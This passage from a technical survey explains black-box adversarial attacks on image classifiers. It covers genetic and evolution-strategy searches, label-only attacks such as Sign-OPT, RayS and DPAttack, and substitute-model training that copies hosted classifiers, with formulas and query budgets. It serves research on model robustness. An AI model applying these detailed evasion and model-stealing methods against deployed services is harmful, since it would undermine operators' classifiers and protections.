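On Inception-v3, with its 268,203 input values, the basic algorithm needed a median of 97,493 queries. Larger search spaces normally need larger populations, but every extra member adds a query per generation. Alzantot and colleagues instead made the search space smaller by evolving a low-resolution noise image and enlarging it to full size with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values.

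In the code, the paper's reduced dimension $d' = 96$ is the side length of the noise image, though it reads like the total number of values. The search therefore covers 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 values, about a tenth of the original number. Each value affects a patch of the image roughly three pixels wide, so neighbouring pixels change together, as they do in Square Attack.

The other change shrinks the mutations when progress stalls:

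$$\rho = \max(0.1,\; 0.5\times 0.9^{k}), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\; 0.4\times 0.9^{k}),$$

where $k$ counts the plateaus so far. A plateau is 100 generations in a row without an improvement in the best fitness. At first, mutation alters half the values by up to 40% of the budget. By the end of a long run, it alters a tenth of them by up to 15%. Square Attack also moves from coarse to fine changes, but on a fixed schedule, whereas GenAttack waits until the coarse changes stop working.

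While the target class's probability is more than 0.4 below the highest class probability, the released code waits 300 generations before counting a plateau, which is longer than the paper's rule requires. Even under the paper's rule, the mutation rate needs 16 plateaus to reach its minimum, which takes at least 8,000 queries at five per generation. A run of median length would have to be stalled most of the time to reach that minimum.

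Together, the two changes cut the median from 97,493 queries to 11,081. Alzantot and colleagues didn't report query counts for each change on ImageNet, so the share due to each is unknown. In an example from Alzantot's instructions for the code, the attack makes the classifier label a squirrel as a parking meter. It took 74,171 queries without the changes and 11,696 with them.

### Counting the queries

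GenAttack carries the best member of each generation over unchanged, so the attacker already has its scores and doesn't need to query it again. The released code therefore counts $S(N-1)+1$ queries for $S$ generations with a population of $N$. With a population of six, the median of 996 queries on MNIST covers 199 generations, compared with 166 if the attacker queried every member each time. Huawei's program counts all six members in every generation, so it would report almost 20% more queries for the same run.

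The population size for MNIST and CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The paper gives it as six, but the commands in Alzantot's instructions set it to four. With four, 996 queries would cover about 332 generations.

Alzantot and colleagues chose a population size of six after a test on 20 images. Larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries overall. The test is large enough to show that trend, but too small to show whether six is better than nearby sizes such as five or eight.

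### Targeted results

Alzantot and colleagues gave each image a random target class. They limited GenAttack to 100,000 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to a million on ImageNet. The medians below cover successful attacks only.

| Dataset and budget | Images | Attack | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.30 | 1,000 | GenAttack | 100% | 996 |
| | | ZOO | 98% | 2,118,222 |
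| CIFAR-10, 0.05 | 1,000 | GenAttack | 96.5% | 804 |
| | | ZOO | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3), 0.05 | 100 | GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 |
| | | GenAttack without the two changes | 100% | 97,493 |
| | | ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 |

GenAttack used over 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO on the small images and about 236 times fewer on ImageNet. However, the attacks had different objectives, since ZOO minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while GenAttack may change every value by the full budget. Alzantot and colleagues set each budget to match ZOO's average l-infinity distortion, which equalises the size of the largest change but not the difficulty of the task. The perfect success rate on ImageNet also comes from only 100 images, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

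Gradient estimators from the same period are a harder test for GenAttack. On Inception-v3, AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients in a compressed noise space, needed a median of 13,099 queries, and the estimator by Ilyas and colleagues needed 14,737. GenAttack needed about 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM and about 25% fewer than the other estimator. The comparison with AutoZOOM understates GenAttack's advantage because AutoZOOM's first successful images had an l-infinity distortion of 0.75, fifteen times GenAttack's budget.

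The 25% saving may be an overestimate. Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 queries for this network and budget, though on different images, and GenAttack saves only 4% compared with that figure. Without the two ImageNet changes, GenAttack needed over six times as many queries as Alzantot and colleagues measured for the estimator, so genetic search alone gave no advantage over gradient estimation.

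Square Attack later did much better, with a targeted median about a quarter of GenAttack's on the same network and budget.

### POBA-GA

GenAttack stops at its first success. *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) describes a genetic attack that keeps searching after that point to make the perturbation smaller. Until a candidate fools the target, its fitness is the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the correct class. After that, the fitness also includes a penalty for the size of the perturbation.

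The size measure sums an S-shaped function of the change at each pixel, which is meant to follow the sensitivity of the human eye. In a test on the VGG-19 network with 5,000 queries per attack, penalising this measure instead of Euclidean length gave perturbations about 25% smaller in Euclidean length. The success rate was 96% in both cases.

The breeding rules differ from GenAttack's too. Each new generation keeps the best candidates from both parents and children. Mutation multiplies a few noise values by factors between 0 and 2, so it can't reverse a value's sign or create noise where there was none. The final perturbation therefore consists of rescaled pieces of the initial candidates, and Chen, Su and colleagues vary the strength, number and size of the initial noise spots to give the search enough material.

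Their selection rule has the same sign problem as GenAttack's printed crossover formula. It gives each candidate a share of the draws equal to its fitness divided by the total fitness, but every fitness is negative before the first success. With two candidates, one at −0.9 would get 90% of the draws and the better one at −0.1 would get 10%. The paper's worked example doesn't reveal the problem because it has only positive values. The search could still make progress with this rule, since the best parents and children survive.

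In untargeted tests on 250 ImageNet images with a population of 50, POBA-GA first succeeded after an average of 471 queries on Inception-v3, 492 on ResNet-50 and 536 on VGG-19, or about ten generations. AutoZOOM took around 1,700 queries on each network, but it succeeded on all the images, while POBA-GA succeeded on 95% to 98%. These figures aren't comparable with Square Attack's, because POBA-GA has no fixed perturbation budget and only the initial noise limits the size of its first successful perturbation. Shrinking the perturbation afterwards raised the average total to between 3,573 and 3,786 queries.

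There is less evidence for other settings. In targeted attacks on 50 images, POBA-GA succeeded on 80% to 84%, depending on the network, but the paper gives no query counts. Chen, Su and colleagues also tried a version that receives only labels and estimates each candidate's probabilities from 100 noisy copies. It succeeded on 73% of images on VGG-19, with a reported average of 6,276 queries to the first success. That average is hard to reconcile with the method, because at 100 queries per candidate it covers only about 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50.

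### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy draws new candidates from a probability distribution rather than mixing pairs of existing ones, then shifts the distribution towards the candidates that did well. In *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) compared several such strategies on image classifiers.

They wrote the perturbation as $\epsilon\tanh(z)$, where $z$ can be any list of numbers. Because $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, every candidate stays within the l-infinity budget without clipping. Perturbations near the corners of the allowed box correspond to very large values of $z$, so strategies that can take long steps have an advantage. In a discrete version, every value moves by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, and the strategy adjusts the probability of each sign. Both versions divide the image into square tiles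 and apply the same noise throughout each tile.

The best-known strategy they tested is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws a group of candidates from a Gaussian distribution and moves the distribution's centre to a weighted average of the best ones. It also updates a covariance matrix, which records the directions and lengths of the steps that worked. The full matrix is slow to handle in high dimensions, so a faster version keeps only the diagonal, with one step length per coordinate.

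At the other extreme, the (1+1) strategy has one parent and one child, which replaces the parent if it is at least as good. The step length doubles after a replacement and shrinks by a factor of $2^{1/4}$ after a failure, so it holds steady overall when one attempt in five succeeds. Meunier and colleagues drew the steps from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very long steps much more often than a Gaussian does.

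All these strategies attacked Inception-v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The untargeted test used 10,000 images and a limit of 10,000 queries, while the targeted test used 1,000 images and a limit of 100,000. Each cell lists the success rate, mean queries and median queries, in that order, with 50 tiles.

| Strategy | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| (1+1), Cauchy steps | 97.3% / 510 / 63 | 83.2% / 9,789 / 6,049 |
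| Diagonal CMA | 98.7% / 623 / 191 | 94.0% / 6,768 / 3,797 |
| Full CMA | 99.2% / 630 / 259 | 100% / 6,662 / 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA, discrete | 97.4% / 485 / 38 | 64.2% / 8,957 / 4,619 |

In the untargeted test, the single-candidate (1+1) strategy's median query count was about a quarter of full CMA's, and it failed slightly more often. Meunier and colleagues found that random tiled noise often fools a network on its own, so an attack can succeed in its first few draws, before the strategy has adapted. Their choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice of strategy. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss reduced the (1+1) strategy's mean from 510 queries to 347 and raised its success rate to 98.8%.

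The targeted test reversed the order. The (1+1) strategy failed on about one image in six, and its mean query count excludes those failures. If each failure used the full 100,000 queries, the strategy averaged about 25,000 queries per image, compared with 6,662 for full CMA.

### When one candidate is enough

Meunier and colleagues attribute the difference to the precision a targeted attack needs. The (1+1) strategy uses one step length for the whole image, while CMA learns which coordinates need long steps and which need short ones. To learn this, it must compare several candidates from the same distribution. The benefit may come more from the learned step lengths than from the population itself. The discrete version's results support this interpretation, since it also has a population but failed on over a third of the targeted images.

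Square Attack shows that a targeted search can also succeed with one candidate and no learned step lengths. On Inception-v3, it matched full CMA's 100% success rate with about 30% fewer queries on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to placing squares anywhere in the image, whereas the evolution strategies keep their tiles on a fixed grid. Well-chosen changes seem to matter more than the number of candidates.

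The consensus-based method from 2025 also moves a group of candidates. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, it averaged a third fewer queries than full CMA but still about twice as many as Square Attack.

A population-based attack has a clearer advantage when waiting time matters more than the number of queries. The members of a generation don't depend on one another, so an attacker can submit them all at once if the service accepts parallel requests. In Square Attack, each image depends on the answer to the previous query, so the queries must be sent one at a time. With 50 members per generation, POBA-GA's 471 queries on Inception-v3 take about ten rounds.

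## Attacks that see only the label: Sign-OPT

Square Attack and GenAttack need scores to decide which changes to keep, so neither works with labels alone. Sign-OPT is one of the label-only attacks that start from a misclassified image and move closer to the original. It searches for the direction in which the class boundary is nearest, and needs only one query to tell whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer.

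### From a random walk to a distance

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge started this line of work in 2017 with the Boundary attack, a random walk along the edge of the misclassified region. At each step, the attack moves the current image in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original roughly constant, and then moves it a little towards the original. If the target still misclassifies the result, the attack keeps it; otherwise, it tries another random direction. The walk makes almost no use of the results of earlier queries, and Cheng and colleagues point out that it has no convergence guarantee.

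OPT, an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind Sign-OPT, turned the problem into ordinary minimisation. Let $f$ now return only a label, let $x_0$ be the original image with correct label $y_0$, and let $\theta$ be a direction in which to change it. The distance to the boundary in that direction is

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\!\left(x_0 + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right) \neq y_0\right\}.$$

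The direction with the smallest $g$ gives the smallest successful perturbation. In a targeted attack, $f$ must instead return the class the attacker wants. The label stays constant over large regions and then jumps, but $g$ usually changes smoothly with the direction, so gradient methods can minimise it.

The attacker has to find $g(\theta)$ by binary search because no single query returns it. The search starts with one distance at which the label is correct and a larger one at which it is wrong. Each query tests the midpoint and halves the interval, so ten queries reduce an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. The label may change more than once along the ray, so the attacker has to scan the interval in small steps before the binary search, unless the interval is already short.

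OPT estimates the slope of $g$ along a random direction $u$ from the difference

$$\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon u)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a small step size, not the perturbation budget. The step has to be small, so the two distances are nearly equal and the searches have to be precise. If they differ by 0.001, for example, the attacker needs to know them to within about 0.0001, which takes 14 queries from an interval of length 1. Cheng and colleagues put OPT's total at around 20,000 queries for one image.

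### One query in place of a search

Sign-OPT gives up the size of the slope and keeps only its sign. The attacker already knows $g(\theta)$, so they go exactly that far in the slightly changed direction and look at the label:

$$\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u)-g(\theta)\big)=
\begin{cases}
+1 & \text{if } f\!\left(x_0+g(\theta)\dfrac{\theta+\epsilon u}{\|\theta+\epsilon u\|}\right)=y_0,\\[2mm]
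-1 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

Suppose the boundary is 5 units away along $\theta$. If the image 5 units away in the new direction has a wrong label, the boundary there is at most 5 units away, so the new direction is at least as good. If the label is still correct, the boundary is normally farther away. However, if the ray enters and leaves a small misclassified region before reaching 5 units, the query gives the wrong sign.

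The attack repeats this test for $Q$ random directions, multiplies each direction by its sign, and averages them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta+\epsilon u_q)-g(\theta)\big)\,u_q, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\hat{g}.$$

This average approximates a gradient because the parts of the $u_q$ vectors along the true gradient of $g$ add up, while the parts at right angles to it tend to cancel. Multiplying by the sign makes the parts along the gradient point the same way every time, but the parts at right angles are still equally likely to point either way.

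The average doesn't give the gradient's length, so the attacker can't use it to calculate a sensible step size $\eta$. The attacker instead uses a line search, trying several step sizes to find one that brings the boundary closer, and then measures the new $g(\theta)$ with a binary search because the next round of sign queries requires it.

### How good the estimate is

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derived how closely such an estimate lines up with the true gradient. If the $Q$ random directions are perpendicular to one another, the expected squared cosine of the angle between the two is

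$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(Q-1)+1\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Cheng and colleagues used $Q = 200$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the formula then gives a typical cosine of about 0.029, or an angle of 88 degrees. The estimate is nearly at right angles to the gradient, but it is still about eleven times better aligned than a single random direction.

Exact slopes along the same 200 directions would give an expected squared cosine of $Q/d$. Keeping only the signs loses about 36% of that, but replacing a 14-query search with one query cuts the number of queries by over 90%, so the net gain in query efficiency should be roughly ninefold. This fits the five- to tenfold reduction in queries that Cheng and colleagues measured against earlier attacks.

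The formula also suggests why the choice of $Q$ is not critical. On a smooth function, the progress from a well-chosen step is proportional to the squared cosine. Doubling $Q$ roughly doubles both the progress per step and the number of sign queries, so progress per query stays about the same. Very small values are less efficient because every step also uses queries for a line search and a binary search. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, $Q$ did not affect the final distortion, but the attack took longer to reach it when $Q$ was small.

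At 200 queries per estimate, a limit of 4,000 queries allows fewer than 20 steps, because the line searches and the choice of a starting direction also use queries. To choose that direction, the attack evaluates $g$ in 100 random directions and takes the best.

Cheng and colleagues also tried a more careful way of combining the signs, SVM-OPT. It looks for the shortest vector $z$ for which $z^\top u_q$ has the observed sign $s_q$ for every $q$. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, solves this problem with the constraint $s_q\,z^\top u_q \ge 1$. The paper prints the constraint as $z^\top u_q \ge s_q$, which does not force a negative sign when $s_q = -1$.

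SVM-OPT performed almost exactly like Sign-OPT on MNIST and CIFAR-10, probably because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. When directions are perpendicular and equal in length, the shortest vector that satisfies all of SVM-OPT's constraints is a multiple of the signed average that Sign-OPT computes.

Another variant took the sign of every entry in the averaged vector, as the existing method ZO-SignSGD does. The one-query test greatly reduced that method's query count too, but Sign-OPT still performed better. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to Sign-OPT keeping the relative sizes of the entries, which ZO-SignSGD discards.

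### What the convergence bound says

Cheng and colleagues proved a convergence result for Sign-OPT. It assumes that $g$ is smooth, that its gradient is never longer than some number $\sigma$, and that the noise in the estimates is symmetric with a single peak. With suitable step sizes, after $T$ steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(\theta)\|_2 = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{Q}}\right).$$

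The last line of the proof has $d/T$ as the first term, but the stated step size leads to the version in the theorem. The first term shrinks as the attack takes more steps, but $d/\sqrt{Q}$ does not. For a 224 × 224 image and $Q=200$, $d/\sqrt{Q}$ is about 10,600, compared with about 32 for the first term after 150 steps.

The $O$ notation omits constants, so these numbers are not predicted gradient lengths. The constants given in the proof make the second term at least $4\sqrt{2}\,d\sigma/\sqrt{Q}$. The theorem already assumes that the gradient is no longer than $\sigma$, so its bound can improve on that assumption only if $Q$ is larger than $32d^2$. That is about 20 million queries per step for an MNIST digit and about 725 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph.

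The bound therefore doesn't explain why the attack works with 200. It is loose because the proof adds up the possible sign errors in all $d$ gradient entries separately. The attack can get many of these signs wrong and still make progress, provided the overall estimate points roughly in the right direction and the line search finds a useful step.

The analysis by Xu and colleagues is closer to this mechanism. They show that, for smooth convex functions, Sign-OPT's gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to $(\ln T)/T$, with no constant error term. But $g$ depends only on the direction of $\theta$, and a convex function with that property must be constant. The rate is therefore at most a guide to how the attack behaves.

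### Results with an l2 budget

Cheng and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with three other label-only attacks on 100 images per dataset. One of them, Guessing Smart, is a Boundary attack that favours certain directions, such as smooth, low-frequency noise. It can also use a substitute model, but Cheng and colleagues turned this off. The table shows the untargeted results on ResNet-50. Each cell gives the l2 distortion and the share of images with a distortion below 3.0.

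| Attack | 4,000 queries | 30,000 queries | 160,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 209.63 / 0% | 17.40 / 16.6% | 4.62 / 41.6% |
| OPT | 83.85 / 2% | 16.77 / 14% | 4.27 / 34% |
| Guessing Smart | 16.69 / 12% | 13.27 / 12% | 12.88 / 12% |
| Sign-OPT | 23.19 / 8% | 2.99 / 50% | 1.21 / 90% |

The paper labels the distortions as averages, but they look like medians. At 30,000 queries, for example, Sign-OPT's distortion is 2.99, and exactly half the images have distortions below 3.0.

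At 4,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeds on only 8% of images, fewer than Guessing Smart. With 100 images, the difference in success rates could be due to chance, but Guessing Smart also has lower distortion. Sign-OPT has taken fewer than 20 steps by then, each in a direction only slightly better than random. Guessing Smart improves quickly at first because of its preferred directions but then barely improves, while Sign-OPT keeps improving for tens of thousands of queries.

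The smaller datasets show the same pattern at lower query counts. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 0.5, Guessing Smart's success rate rose from 75% at 4,000 queries to 80% at 12,000, while Sign-OPT's rose from 73% to 95%. On MNIST, with a threshold of 1.5, Sign-OPT succeeded on 94% of images at 14,000 queries, compared with 36% for OPT and 16.3% for the Boundary attack.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack on the same networks. On ImageNet, it reached a distortion of 1.51 and succeeded on 80% of images, so Sign-OPT beat it at 160,000 queries. Sign-OPT also did better on CIFAR-10 (a distortion of 0.13 compared with 0.25) but worse on MNIST (1.09 compared with 0.88).

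The comparison shows that a label-only attacker can match a standard white-box attack, using up to 160,000 queries for one photograph. It doesn't show that labels are more useful than gradients, since a white-box attacker could run Sign-OPT too. The Carlini–Wagner attack doesn't always find the smallest perturbation, and its result depends on how long it runs and how its two objectives are weighted.

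For targeted attacks, Sign-OPT chooses its starting direction from 100 images of the desired class. On MNIST, it needed about 12,000 queries to match the average distortion of the white-box attack, while the other label-only attacks needed over 120,000.

### HopSkipJump and smaller search spaces

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in the same year as Sign-OPT, also averages random directions according to the labels they produce. It starts from an image on the boundary, adds small random noise to it many times, and checks which noisy copies the target misclassifies. The signed average of the noise approximates the most direct route into the misclassified region. The attack steps in that direction, then uses a binary search along the line towards the original image to return to the boundary.

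Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are described differently, but both test noisy copies of the current boundary point. Sign-OPT allows only noise that keeps the test image at the same distance $g(\theta)$ from the original. Cheng and colleagues found the two attacks comparable on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with HopSkipJump slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ending with less distortion.

Xu and colleagues later tested both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, along with several newer attacks that also use only the target's labels. The table shows the mean l2 distortion for Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a vision transformer.

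| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 / 11.65 | 45.86 / 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 / 8.79 | 53.40 / 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| SurFree | 38.48 / 13.82 | 34.28 / 13.06 | 23.15 | 18.73 |
| QEBA | 16.54 / 3.66 | 31.11 / 7.02 | 9.25 | 8.91 |
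| CGBA-H | 15.12 / 4.10 | 29.24 / 7.81 | 11.56 | 10.83 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 / 9.30 | 41.91 / 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 / 3.92 | 23.04 / 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |

The untargeted results confirm the earlier comparison, with HopSkipJump ahead at 2,000 queries and Sign-OPT ahead at 10,000. In targeted attacks on Swin, Sign-OPT instead leads at 2,000 queries, with a distortion of 44.91 compared with HopSkipJump's 50.96, but its progress then slows and it ends well behind.

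The largest improvements come from searching fewer dimensions. QEBA is HopSkipJump with its random noise restricted to a smaller space, such as low-frequency patterns. At 10,000 queries, this cuts the untargeted distortion on Inception-v4 from 11.65 to 3.66. CGBA-H also samples from a smaller space, and looks for boundary points along a semicircle. SurFree uses geometry instead of estimating a gradient, but it searches the full space. It does better than Sign-OPT early on, but worse by the 10,000-query mark.

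Xu and colleagues' attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to Sign-OPT. It keeps a running record of past updates and estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. In theory, this improves the rate from $(\ln T)/T$ to $1/T^2$, again for convex functions. In practice, momentum alone slightly increased the final untargeted distortion on Inception-v4. It helped in targeted attacks and on Swin, where the targeted distortion fell from 19.95 to 6.96.

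The version called ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 values, a sixteenth of the number in Swin's full input. Because the alignment formula has $d$ in the denominator, the squared cosine could rise by up to a factor of 16 if the gradient lies mostly in the smaller space. On both networks, ARS-OPT-S had roughly half the distortion of ARS-OPT or less at 10,000 queries. At 20,000 queries, it had the lowest targeted distortion of all the attacks Xu and colleagues tested, including those that use a substitute model.

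### RayS and l-infinity budgets

Sign-OPT performs much worse under an l-infinity budget, which limits the largest change to any value. It builds its directions from Gaussian noise, and the largest of 150,528 Gaussian values is typically over four times their root-mean-square size. When that largest value uses the whole budget, a typical value uses less than a quarter of it.

RayS, by Chen and Gu, avoids this waste by considering only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so every value changes by the same amount. Like Square Attack, it searches the corners of the allowed box. It has no scores, so it compares corners by their distance $g$ to the boundary.

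RayS starts with every sign positive, which makes the whole image brighter. Like SignHunter, it then flips the signs in halves, quarters and progressively smaller blocks, but it keeps flips that bring the boundary nearer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that the resulting direction approaches the sign of the true gradient, provided the attack makes only small errors in choosing which blocks to flip.

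The weakness of RayS is that it still measures distances by binary search. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found in *ADBA* that each search took about ten queries on average. They replaced the search with a direct comparison of two candidate directions. If only one direction fools the target at a given distance, its boundary is nearer, and the attacker doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly.

ADBA first tests both candidates at the best distance found so far. If neither fools the target, it discards both. If only one does, that one becomes the new best direction. If both do, the attack tries other distances until one separates them. The best distance to try is the median of the distribution of boundary distances, because each candidate then has an even chance of succeeding. If the two are independent, the chance that exactly one succeeds is

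$$2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12 ,$$

so the attack needs two attempts on average, or four queries. The version that uses an estimated median, ADBA-md, averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in the tests.

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per network, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, mean queries and median queries.

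| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 25.1% / 1,473 / 1,191 | 9.2% / 2,097 / 1,387 | 16.2% / 3,292 / 2,158 |
| Sign-OPT | 42.5% / 2,575 / 1,765 | 22.5% / 3,042 / 1,727 | 30.8% / 3,499 / 1,969 |
| HopSkipJump | 29.5% / 589 / 324 | 12.7% / 1,220 / 401 | 18.8% / 997 / 422 |
| RayS | 100% / 470 / 295 | 98.8% / 1,244 / 721 | 98.8% / 1,005 / 414 |
| ADBA-md | 100% / 198 / 115 | 99.5% / 686 / 273 | 99.7% / 629 / 188 |

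The query counts again cover only successful attacks, so HopSkipJump appears to need about as many queries as RayS on ResNet-50, although it failed on 87% of the images. Under this budget, restricting the search to signs matters far more than refining the gradient estimate. The direct comparison then roughly halves RayS's median query count.

Zheng and colleagues also rank RayS first among label-only attacks that use random search. CISA leads their benchmark overall, in both norms and for both targeted and untargeted attacks. It uses a substitute model to help estimate gradients, as do the attacks in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), so its lead doesn't show what an attacker can do with labels alone.

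### Better starting directions

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening the whole image, a direction that doesn't depend on the image or the target. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, starts from noise that imitates the image's mix of coarse and fine detail. It divides the image into small blocks, measures how much the strength of each frequency varies between blocks, and generates random noise with the same variation. The signs of that noise form the starting direction.

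DPAttack generates its noise without any queries. On ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in the direction of this noise, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction and 0.518 in RayS's. DPAttack therefore starts close to the perturbation budget of 0.05.

DPAttack's search also differs from that of RayS, which cuts the list into equal halves. The starting noise contains runs of neighbouring values with the same sign, and equal halves would break up many of them, so DPAttack keeps each run together and flips groups of runs. Liu and colleagues measured the share of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack succeeded against ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that selects a block size for each image.

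| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage is largest in the first hundred queries and is gone by 5,000, as expected from a better start. With 200 images, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the gap at 50 queries is far too large for that.

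Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same budget. DPAttack changed the top label on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, with a median of 21 to 23 queries. ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. These services use large sets of labels that can overlap in meaning, so some changes may be between near-synonyms, which would matter less than a change of class on ImageNet.

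Finding a direction that works is harder in targeted attacks, because pushing an image far enough in almost any direction changes its label, but rarely to one particular class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, measured how often a sign direction reaches the desired class at any distance. When they took the signs from the difference between the original image and a random image of another class, the direction reached the desired class in 21.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5% on ImageNet. When they used an image of the desired class instead, the shares rose to 38.7% and 10.1%.

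Even with a suitable reference image, about 90% of directions fail on ImageNet. Keeping only the signs discards how much each value should change, so the ray may not pass near the reference image. GuidedRay therefore generates many varied versions of one or more reference images and tests each resulting direction with one query. Once a direction works, the attack uses the search from RayS to shorten the distance.

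Yuan and colleagues report that GuidedRay had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared in targeted tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, at limits from 500 to 5,000 queries. In the same tests, RayS did not consistently beat the older attacks. Zheng and colleagues found RayS the best random-search method for targeted attacks, but that comparison included only other random searches, such as the Boundary attack's descendants.

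## Training a substitute by querying the target

The attacks described so far need new queries to the target for every image. An attacker can instead use queries to train a model that imitates the target, then run white-box attacks on that copy for any number of images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this against remotely hosted classifiers in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using only labels and a few starting images.

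### The training loop

Before the training loop starts, the attacker collects a small seed set that covers every class, for example ten images of each digit, and picks an architecture suited to the task, such as a small convolutional network.

1. Query the target for the label of every new image in the set.
2. Train the substitute on all the labelled images.
3. From each image, make a new one by taking a small step in a direction that changes the substitute's output.
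4. Add the new images to the set and return to the first step.

The third step uses the substitute's Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a substitute $F$ that outputs class probabilities, the entry for class $k$ and pixel value $i$ is

$$J_F(x)[k,i] = \frac{\partial F_k(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Let $O(x)$ be the label that the target gives to $x$. The attacker takes the row of the Jacobian for that class, keeps only the signs, and computes

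$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[O(x)]\big),$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ in most of the experiments. This takes no queries, because the attacker owns the substitute. The target then labels $x'$, and if the substitute had predicted something else, the next round of training corrects it. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying with Gaussian noise, but substitutes trained that way did not learn.

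As printed, the formula raises the substitute's probability for the label the image already has, so it moves the image away from the class boundary. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, implement the same attack with the sign of the loss gradient, which for cross-entropy points in the opposite direction. Papernot and colleagues used both directions by reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. After nine rounds against an MNIST network, this raised the share of test images on which substitute and target agreed from 78% to 89%. They suggest that reversing helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range. The reversed steps may also help by moving images toward the boundary, where a label is more informative.

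### Doubling and reservoir sampling

Each round makes one new image from every existing one, so the set doubles. The attacker keeps the old labels, so the total number of queries equals the size of the set. With $n$ seed images and $\rho$ rounds of augmentation, the total is $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$. A hundred seeds require 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten.

Early queries improve the substitute's agreement with the target much more than later ones. When Moshruba and Parsa ran the loop against an ordinary MNIST network, agreement was 72% after the 100 seed images, 90% after 800 queries and 96% after 102,400.

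Papernot and colleagues limit the growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a list of unknown length so that each has the same chance. The algorithm keeps the first $\kappa$ items. After that, it keeps the $i$-th item in the whole list with probability $\kappa/i$, in place of a randomly chosen one of the $\kappa$ it holds. The attacker lets the set double for $\sigma$ rounds, then extends only $\kappa$ sampled images in each later round, for a total of

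$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho-\sigma)$$

queries. With $n=100$, $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

With both refinements, agreement on the MNIST network after nine rounds was 83%, still above the 78% of the original loop, which by these formulas used 16 times as many queries. Against a decision tree, however, the refinements reduced agreement from 63% to 49%.

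### Results on hosted models

Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST training images to MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, which trained a 95% accurate classifier without revealing its architecture or weights. They built one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, augmenting each set over six rounds. They report making 6,400 queries, which fits the trackpad set; the 150 test images would take 9,600.

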